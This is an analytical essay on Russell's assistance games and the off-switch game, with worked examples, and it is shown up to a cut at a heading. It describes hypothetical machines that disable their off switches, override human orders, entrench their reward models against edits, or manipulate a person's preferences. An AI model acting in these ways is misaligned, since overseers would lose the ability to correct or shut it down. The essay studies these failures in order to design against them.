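# The claim that assistance-game agents have no objectives of their own

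## Assistance games and the claim that the machine has no interests of its own

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share a single payoff, which measures how well things go by the person's own preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to work them out from what the person does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, has argued since the mid-2010s that researchers should rebuild AI on this model. He holds that the resulting machines would have no interests of their own and would let people correct them and switch them off. If he is right, people could keep control of a machine far more capable than themselves without having to overpower it, because the machine would have no interests of its own to defend.

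### The standard model

The proposal starts from Russell's argument in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, that AI researchers took a definition of human intelligence and applied it unchanged to machines. Under that definition, anything, human or machine, is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. In the resulting practice, which Russell calls the standard model, a designer writes down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he finds the same scheme outside AI, where control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise somebody's welfare. Reinforcement learning is a clear example within AI. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each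 state or action according to how good it is meant to be for the people the system serves, and the system learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward.

When a designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot optimises it anyway. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced assistance games under that older name, borrows an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

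A vacuum cleaner's owner can simply reset it, but Russell's large-scale example is more serious. Social media companies built algorithms to maximise clicks, and in his account the algorithms got more clicks by changing users than by pleasing them, since people with extreme views click more predictably. The mechanism is plausible, but how much of the past decade's political polarisation it explains is an open empirical question. The argument about fixed objectives does not depend on the answer.

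A capable machine with a fixed objective also acquires a reason to protect itself. As Russell writes in his slides *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if no programmer gave it a survival instinct.

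### Three principles and a game

Russell's remedy is to change one word of the definition, so that machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. The difficulty is that our objectives are in us, not in the machines. Russell addresses this with three principles, which Quanta Magazine reprinted in an article on his work. The first is: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The other two are that the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that whatever it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

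Russell uses "behaviour" broadly, counting commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artefacts and social structures as evidence of what people want. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview, he adds books, including novels, from which a machine could form a general picture of human preferences before it meets anyone. He also explains that the principle that makes the machine safe is its uncertainty about its objective. A machine that is certain of its objective carries on regardless of what anyone says to it, whereas an uncertain machine treats a shout of "stop" as information about what people want.

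Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into a formal game. They define it as a tuple:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the machine (the R stands for robot). $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. $\Theta$ is a set of reward parameters. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ specifies one candidate account of what the human wants, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward under that account. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

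The game starts with a random draw of a state and a $\theta$ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human observes $\theta$. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and then receive the same reward, $R$. In the kitchen game of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, the human and robot each receive 1 if they prepare the recipe the human wants. The best solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

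To play its part well, the machine needs a way to infer what the human wants from what the human does. Russell had proposed one in 1998, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour, while the inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Quanta Magazine describes an example from Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, in which a two-armed robot watches a person lay a table. When the person puts a fork to the left of a plate, it could mean that forks belong to the left of plates or that this person wants a fork on that particular spot on the table.

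Some invented numbers show how the machine can tell. Say it begins by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are its prior. The first demonstration fits both hypotheses equally well, so it leaves them at one half. Now the person moves the plate and again puts the fork to its left. Someone who cares about the plate would do this, let us say, nine times in ten, and someone who cares about the spot only one time in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

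$$P(\text{plate} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The updated probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, are the posterior, and they become the prior for the machine's next observation. Another demonstration of the same kind raises the probability of the plate hypothesis to about 0.99. The "nine times in ten" is an assumption about how people act on their preferences, and the machine needs some assumption of that sort.

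An assistance game goes further than this, because the human knows that the machine is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the value the person puts on a paperclip, and $1 - \theta$ is the value of a staple. The person moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then works alone and can make ninety staples, fifty of each, or ninety paperclips.

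A person with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. If only the first move counted, the person would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make ninety more, worth 45.9 to this person, while a robot that sees one of each will make fifty of each, worth 50. The person does better to give up 0.02 now and gain 4.1 later. For any $\theta$, starting with two staples leads to a total of $92(1 - \theta)$ and starting with one of each leads to 51, so the mixed move is better than two staples when $\theta$ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. An observer who assumed that the first move simply showed what the person likes best would conclude that the person values the two products equally. But the person makes the mixed move to teach the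 robot, and has a reason to do so only because the robot will use what it learns for the person's benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot is working alone, with nothing more to observe, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average $\theta$ under its posterior. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third. A robot that began with all values of $\theta$ equally likely and then saw two staples has a posterior spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, so it behaves exactly as if $\theta$ were 1/6. This posterior-weighted average of the candidate reward functions is the machine's estimate of what the human wants.

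Few assistants deployed today are built as assistance-game agents. Developers mostly train a large network to predict text and then to score well on human ratings or automatic checks, without giving it explicit probabilities over what its user wants. Russell wrote in 2022 that almost all current systems belonged to the standard model, so his claim concerns a proposed design.

### What Russell says about the machine's interests

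Economists call the difficulty of getting one party to act for another the principal–agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants profit, but an employee (the agent) wants other things as well, so the employer has to design pay and promotion to get the employee to serve the firm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that their own model differs because the agents in economics are people with their own desires, whereas misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", since a designer who could state the correct reward function could program it in. Russell has since said more bluntly that the robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own.

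The office-supplies game illustrates his point. The person loses a little by making a less-preferred pair of items to teach the robot, but only because the robot doesn't know $\theta$. The robot has no preference of its own for paperclips, so the two have nothing to bargain over, and a bonus would not make the robot try harder.

Russell makes the same claim elsewhere. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he considers a machine that must act for many people at once. He writes that its position is close to that of a moral person or government, but not identical, because the machine "has no preferences of its own" to weigh. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from his book in which he says the "most common misunderstanding" is that he wants to install a single value system of his own design.

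Russell extends the point to survival. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a short summary of *Human Compatible*, reports that the machine he proposes places no value on its own existence and would avoid damage only if its owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell contrasted his first principle with Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to preserve itself. He thinks the law is unnecessary. A machine that exists to satisfy human preferences already has a reason to stay in working order, because it can't help anyone if it is broken.

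So self-preservation remains in the design as a means to the human's ends, and its strength depends on how useful the machine computes itself to be. According to the same summary of the book, a purely altruistic machine might disable its off-switch to keep doing valuable things for people. Russell relies on his second principle to prevent this, using a theorem that an uncertain machine can gain by leaving the decision to the human. Selflessness alone therefore does not make a machine accept correction, since a selfless machine that is sure it knows best may still resist being switched off.

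Russell qualified his own account when Robert Wiblin asked him, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, what would become of the plan if AI systems turned out to have a welfare of their own. Russell replied that machine consciousness is mostly irrelevant to safety but does bear on the rights of machines. If they really had subjective experience, "we do have a real problem", he said, and people might not be able to go ahead with the enterprise at all. Wiblin suggested building machines that would be extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell disliked that too, because we would object to such a fate for a human being. If "interests" means welfare, the claim that the machine has none is an assumption about what such machines will be like, and it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the tuple above.

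### The objective in the first principle

The first principle explicitly gives the machine an objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. Nobody wants a robot that wants coffee for itself, so they propose one that "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human" and gets better at it as it learns. Yet the same paper ends by recommending that designers should not "put a specific purpose into the machine at all". Russell's slides contain the same tension. One describes a robot that does not know the human's value function "but wants to maximize it". A later one, on how to stop a robot from disabling its off-switch, gives the answer "robot isn't given an objective!"

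The two statements can both be true if they concern different things. The designer fixes the instruction to serve this person's preferences but leaves the machine to work out what those preferences are. Their content is the "specific purpose" that nobody programs. That seems to be what Russell means, and it is a reasonable design. It is also a more modest claim than that the machine has no objective, because a machine must assume something about the preferences in order to act, and when it can learn nothing more, it acts on its own estimate.

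The phrase "of its own" is also a problem. In Science Focus, Russell writes that machines in general "have no objectives of their own", which he says is why AI researchers had to give them some. By that standard, the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt has no objective of its own either. Russell stresses that the fixed objectives he fears will be ones "that we ourselves have inserted", and that the danger doesn't require a machine to wake up and choose its own ends. A machine can therefore get all its objectives from people and still resist when they try to switch it off. If having no objectives of its own is to explain why an assistance-game machine would behave differently, the phrase must refer to something other than where the objectives came from.

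## What it would mean for a machine to have an objective of its own

In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said that his proposed robot "does not have any objective of its own" in response to the worry that machines will learn bad behavior from people. For example, a machine that watches a passport official take bribes might learn to take them too. Russell replied that it would work out that the official needs money to send his children to school, and would help with that instead of stealing. Earlier in the talk, he had said that the robot has no interest in preserving its own existence. That is a different claim, since a machine with no wish to survive could still take up bribery. He also made a third, separate claim that the robot would let people switch it off.

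### Four senses

"An objective of its own" has at least four readings. Each comes with a test.

1. Self-interest. The machine values its own survival or welfare for itself. To test for this, take two outcomes that are equally good for the human and differ only in whether the machine survives. A self-interested machine prefers the one in which it does.
2. An independent aim. Something other than the human's preferences fixes what the machine ultimately aims at. Imagine that the human had wanted something different. If the same outcome would still count as success for the machine, its aim is independent.
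3. Overriding. The machine acts on its own estimate of what the human wants, against the human's correction. The test is an order to stop, given when the machine's estimate favours carrying on even after it has taken the order into account. An overriding machine carries on.
4. Entrenchment. The machine resists changes to its prior or its reward model. Engineers try to edit its starting probabilities, its list of candidate reward functions or its rule for interpreting behaviour, and it blocks the edit, evades it or later undoes it.

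The words "for itself" in the definition of self-interest exclude the coffee-fetching robot, which disables its off switch only to make sure the coffee arrives. If a second robot were certain to bring the same coffee, the first would have no reason to resist being scrapped.

The coffee robot has an independent aim, even though people wrote its objective. Independence in this sense depends on what would count as success now, and this robot would succeed by getting coffee even if nobody wanted any anymore. A self-interested machine always has some independence, since its own survival is at least one aim that human preferences don't fix. But a machine can have an independent aim without being self-interested, as the coffee robot does.

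Overriding concerns a single action, while entrenchment concerns whatever will decide the machine's later actions. A machine that learns changes its probabilities all the time without anyone editing it, but an edit changes what it would conclude from the same observations. In the table-laying example, the machine was 90% sure of the plate hypothesis after one demonstration in which the plate was moved. If an engineer changed its assumptions about how people act from nine in ten and one in ten to six in ten and four in ten, it would be only 60% sure after the same demonstration.

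### Four cases

Familiar cases show how much the senses differ. In each, the person served is Harriet, Russell's name for the human in *Human Compatible*, or someone in her position.

| | Self-interest (1) | Independent aim (2) | Overriding (3) | Entrenchment (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Devoted butler | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Doctor with an unconscious patient | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
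| Guardian who overrules a ward | No | Depends on her standard | Yes | Not if she accepts the court's rulings |

AI researchers call anything that perceives and acts an agent, so even a thermostat is one. Suppose Harriet sets hers to 20 degrees, then gets a fever and wants the room warmer. 20 degrees still counts as success for the thermostat, so its aim is independent of what she wants. But the thermostat doesn't estimate what she wants, and it can't stop her from turning the dial. An independent aim causes problems only in a machine that can foresee interference and act to prevent it.

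The devoted butler has savings, a bad back and plans for his retirement. He is self-interested, so Harriet doesn't determine everything he aims at. Yet he stops when she tells him to, even if he thinks she is making a mistake, and when she crosses out an entry in his notebook of her tastes, he follows the new version. So an agent can have interests of its own and still be thoroughly deferential. Another butler might obey every order immediately but copy the old entries back into the notebook each night. He never overrides Harriet, but he is entrenched because her corrections to the notebook last only a day.

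A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to act on her estimate of what the patient would choose. Suppose she acts only on this estimate and not on any interests of her own. She isn't overriding anyone, because the patient isn't objecting. If the patient wakes and refuses the treatment, the doctor may stop or carry on, and we can't tell which from what she did earlier. Similarly, if a machine has served Harriet well for years and she has never tried to stop it, we can't tell from its past behavior whether it would let her.

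A guardian looks after an elderly man who wants to send his savings to a stranger on the telephone. She blocks the transfer and gains nothing by it. She has overridden him, but whether she has an aim independent of his depends on the standard she applies. If she applies what lawyers call substituted judgement, she decides as he would have decided with a clear mind, and so still aims at what he wants. The best-interests standard has her decide by what is good for him, which may be something he has never wanted. She could block the transfer under either standard, so the block alone doesn't show whether she has an aim of her own.

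Some of Russell's own examples involve mild guardianship. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do at some point with a child, because people in the long run don't want to become dependent on machines. The machine would put a longer-term preference that it attributes to the person ahead of the person's immediate request. At the end of the TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether one could hard-wire a machine to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. Russell called that "a terrible idea" and asked him to imagine a self-driving car with a five-year-old passenger. Russell evidently doesn't want a machine that defers to everyone in all circumstances, so he can't be denying all four senses without qualification.

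### Wanting whatever Harriet wants

Philosophers use the terms *de dicto* and *de re* for the difference that the test for an independent aim identifies. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains them with a sentence from the logician W. V. Quine, "I want a sloop". Read *de dicto* (roughly, "about what is said"), the sentence means that the speaker wants to own a sloop, and any sloop might do. Read *de re* ("about the thing"), it means that the speaker wants a particular sloop.

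"The machine wants what Harriet wants" is ambiguous in the same way. Say that Harriet wants roses along the south wall. On the *de re* reading, the machine's aim is roses along the south wall, which happens to be what Harriet wants. On the *de dicto* reading, its aim is that Harriet should have whatever she wants, and it plants roses because it believes that she wants them. In the notation of the assistance game, the two machines maximise

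$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta_{\text{roses}}) \quad \text{and} \quad R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

respectively, where $\theta$ stands for Harriet's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. If Harriet is a rose-lover, the two formulas give every action the same score. If she would rather grow vegetables, the formula on the left still rewards roses and the one on the right rewards a vegetable bed.

The basic game draws $\theta$ at the start and never changes it, so this comparison is between different people the machine might serve. A real Harriet also changes her mind. If she gives up on roses in May, the *de dicto* machine digs them up and plants beans, with the same aim as before. The *de re* machine goes on planting roses, and it now has a reason to keep her away from the flower bed.

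The *de dicto* aim needs careful wording. Lillehammer points out that a desire to do what is right keeps a person's conduct in line with her judgements only if it takes the form "if some action is right, then I do it". A desire that there be some right action that one does is too weak. A machine with the corresponding weak aim, that there be something Harriet wants which it does, could satisfy it by making her one cup of tea. The stronger form also has a gap once preferences can change, because the machine could change Harriet's wishes to match her garden instead of changing the garden. A designer would have to add that preferences the machine has induced in her do not count.

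Lillehammer was writing about people. His opponent, Michael Smith, had used the distinction in *The Moral Problem* (1994) against externalists, who hold that judging an action to be right doesn't by itself motivate anyone to do it. In Lillehammer's account of the argument, a friend convinces a lifelong libertarian that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now be motivated to vote for them. Her old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the change. A standing *de dicto* desire to do whatever is right can explain it, but Smith thinks that good people aren't moved that way. He imagines a man who saves his wife rather than a stranger only because he believes it is right and wants to do what is right. Smith calls such a motive a moral fetish, since the wife herself is incidental to it.

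Lillehammer replies that the general desire to do the right thing often keeps decent people from acting badly. A woman who has temporarily lost her affection for her husband meets someone charming at a party. She doesn't care about her husband's feelings at that moment, but she judges that an affair would be wrong, and her standing desire to do the right thing holds her back. *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* defends Smith by arguing that rightness itself is not a worthwhile goal, whereas Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, challenges Smith's charge of fetishism.

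Russell doesn't need to settle whether such a motive is admirable, because he needs only a machine that drops a particular goal when it learns that the goal was wrong. The voter does this on the account Smith rejects. Her general aim stays constant, but when her belief changes, her particular aim changes with it, and she keeps no loyalty to the old party. The indifference that makes Smith's husband seem cold would be an advantage in a gardening robot, which should not be attached to roses.

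However, the voter switches parties because she has changed her own mind. A desire to do whatever is right leads a person to act on her own judgement of what is right, and gives her no reason to obey anybody. In one of Lillehammer's examples, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and goes to the police because he judges that it is right, knowing that his son will be executed. Similarly, a machine that aims to give Harriet whatever she wants acts on its own judgement of what she wants. What Harriet tells the machine affects its behaviour only by changing that judgement.

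Lillehammer also separates a desire to do what is right from a desire to do what one *believes* is right, and he accuses Smith of conflating the two. Both sides of this distinction appear in the assistance game. The game scores the machine by Harriet's true $\theta$, so a machine that plants roses for a vegetable grower fails by its own standard. But at any moment the machine can only do what it believes will serve her best.

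### Russell's argument in steps

With these distinctions in hand, Russell's case can take the following form.

1. The machine's sole ultimate aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The content of that aim depends on what the human in fact prefers, and not on a description of her preferences stored in the machine.
3. The machine is uncertain what she prefers.
4. Her behaviour, including an order to stop, is evidence of what she prefers.
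5. So the machine has no goal independent of hers.
6. So it has no reason to resist her correction.

Step 1 rules out self-interest, because a machine with a sole aim can seek survival only as a means to that aim. But it doesn't by itself rule out an independent aim. If Harriet happens to want only that roses be planted, a machine built to plant roses could count as having the sole aim of satisfying her preferences on a *de re* reading, since it aims at what she in fact wants. Step 2 excludes this case by requiring the *de dicto* reading, on which the machine must aim to satisfy her preferences, whatever they are.

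Step 5, which denies that the machine has an independent goal, then follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. It does not depend on uncertainty or evidence, since a machine that knew Harriet's preferences perfectly would also have no independent goal. Uncertainty and evidence matter in step 6.

Step 6 is a claim about overriding, and the argument moves from sense 2 to sense 3 between steps 5 and 6. If the machine has no independent goal, it and Harriet can't have conflicting goals, but they can still disagree about how to achieve the goal they share. Two surgeons who care only about saving a patient may disagree about whether to operate. The guardian who goes by substituted judgement blocks the transfer even though she satisfies everything up to step 5. Her aim is what the ward really wants, she isn't certain what that is, and she treats what he says as evidence.

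In the TED talk, Russell fills the gap by having the machine assume that the human might switch it off, "but only if I'm doing something wrong". The machine doesn't know what counts as wrong, but it doesn't want to do it, so it should let the human switch it off. If Harriet tries to switch the machine off only when stopping is better for her than letting it continue, then step 6 follows, because letting her do so is the best way for the machine to achieve its own aim.

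A weaker assumption would also do. Let $a$ be the action that the machine was about to take and $o$ Harriet's order to stop, and shorten the reward to $R(a; \theta)$. A machine that maximises expected reward has no reason to resist the order if

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta) \mid o] \le \mathbb{E}[R(\text{stop};\theta) \mid o].$$

Both sides are averages over the machine's posterior after it has heard the order. Step 4 allows the order to change those averages. Step 3 is included because, by Bayes' rule, a machine that had assigned a probability of one to a single account of Harriet's preferences would keep it at one whatever she said. But neither step determines how much the order will change the machine's estimates, which depends on how sure it was beforehand and how often it expects Harriet to be wrong. The guardian hardly changes her estimate when the ward protests, because she thinks his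 judgement about strangers on the telephone has failed. Russell said in the talk that the machine's incentive to allow the switch-off is "directly tied to the degree of uncertainty" about its objective, so step 6 holds more strongly in some cases than in others.

No step in the argument directly addresses entrenchment. One could stretch "correction" in step 6 to cover edits to the prior, but steps 3 and 4 already assume a prior and a rule for interpreting behaviour. Anderson came close to the issue when he asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from rewriting its own goals. Russell answered that the machine would become more certain only as it became more correct, and that its designers would build it to interpret the evidence correctly. His answer covers a machine that learns within a sound model, but not what the machine would do if an engineer decided that the model was unsound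 and tried to change it.

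## Why uncertainty about human preferences gives a reason to accept being switched off

A machine that shares Harriet's goal will accept her order to stop only if the order makes stopping look better to it than carrying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model simple enough to calculate when this happens. Russell, a co-author, uses the same model in *Human Compatible* to argue that people could keep the ability to switch off a machine more intelligent than themselves.

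### One round and three moves

The game lasts a single round. The machine has one possible action, $a$, and moves first. It can do $a$ at once, without giving Harriet a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose $a$ and wait, and Harriet then either allows $a$ or switches the machine off.

Let $U_a$ be the utility of $a$ to Harriet, compared with having the machine off. In the notation used earlier, $U_a = R(a;\theta) - R(\text{stop};\theta)$. Harriet knows this number, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't write her utility function down correctly, so she can't just hand it over, but she can say yes or no to a proposal. Both players receive the same payoff:

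| Machine's move | Harriet chooses "off" | Harriet chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Propose $a$ and wait | $0$ | $U_a$ |
| Do $a$ at once | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | $0$ | $0$ |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the machine's incentive to defer by taking the expected value of proposing and subtracting the value of the better of its other two moves:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

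Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that Harriet lets the machine go ahead when the action is worth $U_a$ to her. If $\Delta$ is positive, the machine proposes the action and waits. If $\Delta$ is negative, the machine either acts without asking her or switches itself off.

Now suppose that Harriet is rational, which in this game means that she lets the machine go ahead exactly when $U_a$ is zero or more. The calculation is easiest with the good and bad cases kept apart:

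$$G = \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\Pr(U_a > 0), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\Pr(U_a < 0)$$

$G$ is the benefit the machine expects from the cases in which Harriet would welcome the action, and $L$ is the harm it expects from the cases in which she wouldn't. Acting at once brings both, for a total of $G - L$. Switching off brings neither. Waiting brings $G$ without $L$, because Harriet blocks the harmful cases and only those. The incentive is therefore

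$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L,\, 0\} = \min\{L,\, G\}.$$

Neither $G$ nor $L$ can be negative, so $\Delta$ can't be either. Proposing is therefore never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, which is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1. The second part is that proposing is strictly better than the alternatives if the machine gives some probability to the action helping Harriet and some to it harming her, because $G$ and $L$ are then both positive.

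### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with a machine that works as Harriet's personal assistant and could book her into an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her, net of the price, could be anything from −40 to +60, and the machine assigns equal probability to every value in that range, so the average is +10. If its only options were to book or drop the plan, it would book, despite a 40% chance of making her unhappy.

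Suppose the machine explains the plan and waits. The booking has a 60% chance of being worth something to Harriet, with an average value of 30 in those cases. In the other 40%, she switches it off and the result is 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, against 10 for booking at once, so the incentive to defer is 8. The formula gives the same result, since $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Other ranges show what the incentive depends on. Russell also mentions a range of −60 to +40. With that range, a machine that couldn't ask would drop the plan. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a philosopher's critique of the model, considers a machine that is 90% sure the person wants the hotel, with a range of −10 to +90. The last row adds a range with no negative values.

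| Range of possible values | Best move without asking | Value of that move | Value of waiting | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | Book | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −60 to +40 | Drop the plan | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −10 to +90 | Book | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to +20 | Book | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The machine that is 90% sure still does slightly better by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the reasoning holds even when the machine is highly confident. In the last row the machine is also uncertain, since it doesn't know whether the booking is worth 1 or 19 to Harriet. But it is sure that she won't mind, so her answer can't change what it does. The machine has a reason to defer only if it is unsure whether the action is better than doing nothing, not just how much better.

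Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve. The incentive grows with the curve's standard deviation and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. With a mean of 10, the incentive is about 4 when the standard deviation is 20, about 0.8 when it is 10, and 0.04 when it is 5.

In the limiting case, the machine is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10. If it is also sure that Harriet will choose correctly, proposing and booking are both worth 10, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it thinks there is one chance in a hundred that she will refuse by mistake, proposing is worth 9.9, so it books without her. Corollary 1 of the paper gives the general result that, for a machine certain of $U_a$, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. A machine that is certain therefore never has a positive reason to defer, and the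 slightest doubt about Harriet's judgement makes it bypass her. An uncertain machine bypasses her only if that doubt outweighs the value of what she might tell it.

Asking can also take up Harriet's time. Russell adds a penalty for this and concludes that the larger it is, the more uncertain the machine must be before it asks her. With a penalty of 1, the machine in the first row of the table would still ask and the one in the third row would not. This seems sensible for hotel bookings, but the game has only one move for going ahead without asking, and it covers both an assistant that books a room on its own initiative and a machine that disables its off switch. A real machine could act without asking and leave the switch alone. Saving Harriet's time is a reason to book the room without asking her, but not a reason to disable the switch.

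To be certain about $U_a$, the machine must know more than Harriet's tastes. It might know exactly what she likes in a hotel but not that this one has closed for repairs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in a footnote that a machine that knew a person's utility function exactly could still need an off switch, because it might lack some fact that the person has and choose something she knows to be disastrous. So the incentive to defer comes from anything relevant that Harriet knows and the machine doesn't, whether about her preferences or the world.

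The model simplifies matters by assuming that Harriet knows the action's exact value. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, object that earlier work assumed that humans know everything the AI knows. In the settings that worry people most, the AI might have vast amounts of information that humans lack. Harriet's refusal would then be evidence of how the plan looks to someone who knows less about the hotel than the machine does.

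### Harriet and the lightning

Suppose that lightning, instead of Harriet, switches the machine off 40% of the time while it waits, exactly as often as before. Lightning stops good bookings as often as bad ones, so the bookings that survive are still worth 10 on average, and waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Booking at once is worth 10, so the machine would book immediately and, if it could, protect itself from lightning.

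Waiting also gains the machine nothing if the switch-off is independent of $U_a$. If the machine gets to go ahead with probability $p$, waiting is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U_a]$. This lies between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, so it can't exceed the better of switching off and acting. It can equal it, for example when $\mathbb{E}[U_a] = 0$.

Harriet and the lightning differ by 12 points (18 against 6), and all 12 come from the match between her decisions and the value of the booking. In statistical terms, this is the covariance between her permission and $U_a$:

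$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)]\,\mathbb{E}[U_a] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U_a),\, U_a) = 0.6 \times 10 + 12$$

A machine that waits for Harriet loses 4 because it may not get to act, and gains 12 because she stops it in the right cases. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of belief, treating human interference as a credible signal that changes what the agent expects to happen if it doesn't shut down.

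This also explains why the coffee-fetching robot has a reason to resist being switched off, even though, like the hotel assistant, it has an off switch and a human beside it. Its payoff is coffee, and Harriet doesn't base her decision to switch it off on how much coffee there will be. She may do it because the kitchen is on fire. Her decision is no more informative about coffee than a lightning strike, so the robot has the same reason to protect itself from her as from lightning. The hotel assistant treats her differently because its payoff is what she is judging.

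### When uncertainty makes no difference

Russell often presents uncertainty as the ingredient that makes the machine safe, but uncertainty on its own changes nothing. If no further evidence about $\theta$ can ever reach the machine, it maximises its estimate, like the office-supplies robot once it was working alone. The reason is that, for any fixed sequence of states and actions,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\Big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \bar{R}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \bar{R}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[R(s,a;\theta)].$$

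Averaging the total rewards gives the same result as adding up the average rewards, so a machine with a thousand candidate reward functions behaves exactly like a machine with the single reward function $\bar{R}$, its estimate. An assistant that can't consult Harriet books the hotel whether it spreads its probability over values from −40 to +60 or is certain that the value is 10. It has the same reason as the coffee robot to keep its power on, and an engineer who looked only at its behaviour couldn't tell that it was uncertain.

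Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, concede that a machine can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average. They call this well known and suggest it is why much of AI research has ignored uncertainty about rewards. They reply that the argument rests on the assumption that the machine can't learn more about its reward, and that an off switch in a person's hand violates this assumption. Harriet may say something tomorrow that changes which action is best.

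The equation above fails in that case because the machine's plan can branch. "Book if she agrees, otherwise don't" leads to a booking under some values of $\theta$ and to nothing under others. If the machine averaged over $\theta$ first, it would value the booking at 10 whatever she said, and the plan at 0.6 × 10 = 6, as if her answer were as unrelated to $\theta$ as a lightning strike. To get 18, it has to keep the candidate values of $\theta$ separate until she has answered.

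How much this matters depends on how likely the evidence is to arrive. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an assistance game in which the machine has a probability $p$ of learning the true reward function at each time step. Until it does, its best policy trades off the average reward, as in the equation above, against how well it could go on to do from its current position, averaged over all the reward functions that might be the true one. This second quantity is high when the machine has kept its options open, for instance by not breaking a vase that somebody may turn out to value. At $p = 0$ only the average reward counts, and as $p$ rises the machine has more reason to keep its options open.

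In that game, the true reward function arrives at random, and the machine can receive it without giving anyone control. In the off-switch game, Harriet's decision is the only source of information. Theorem 1 relies on this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

### Good's theorem

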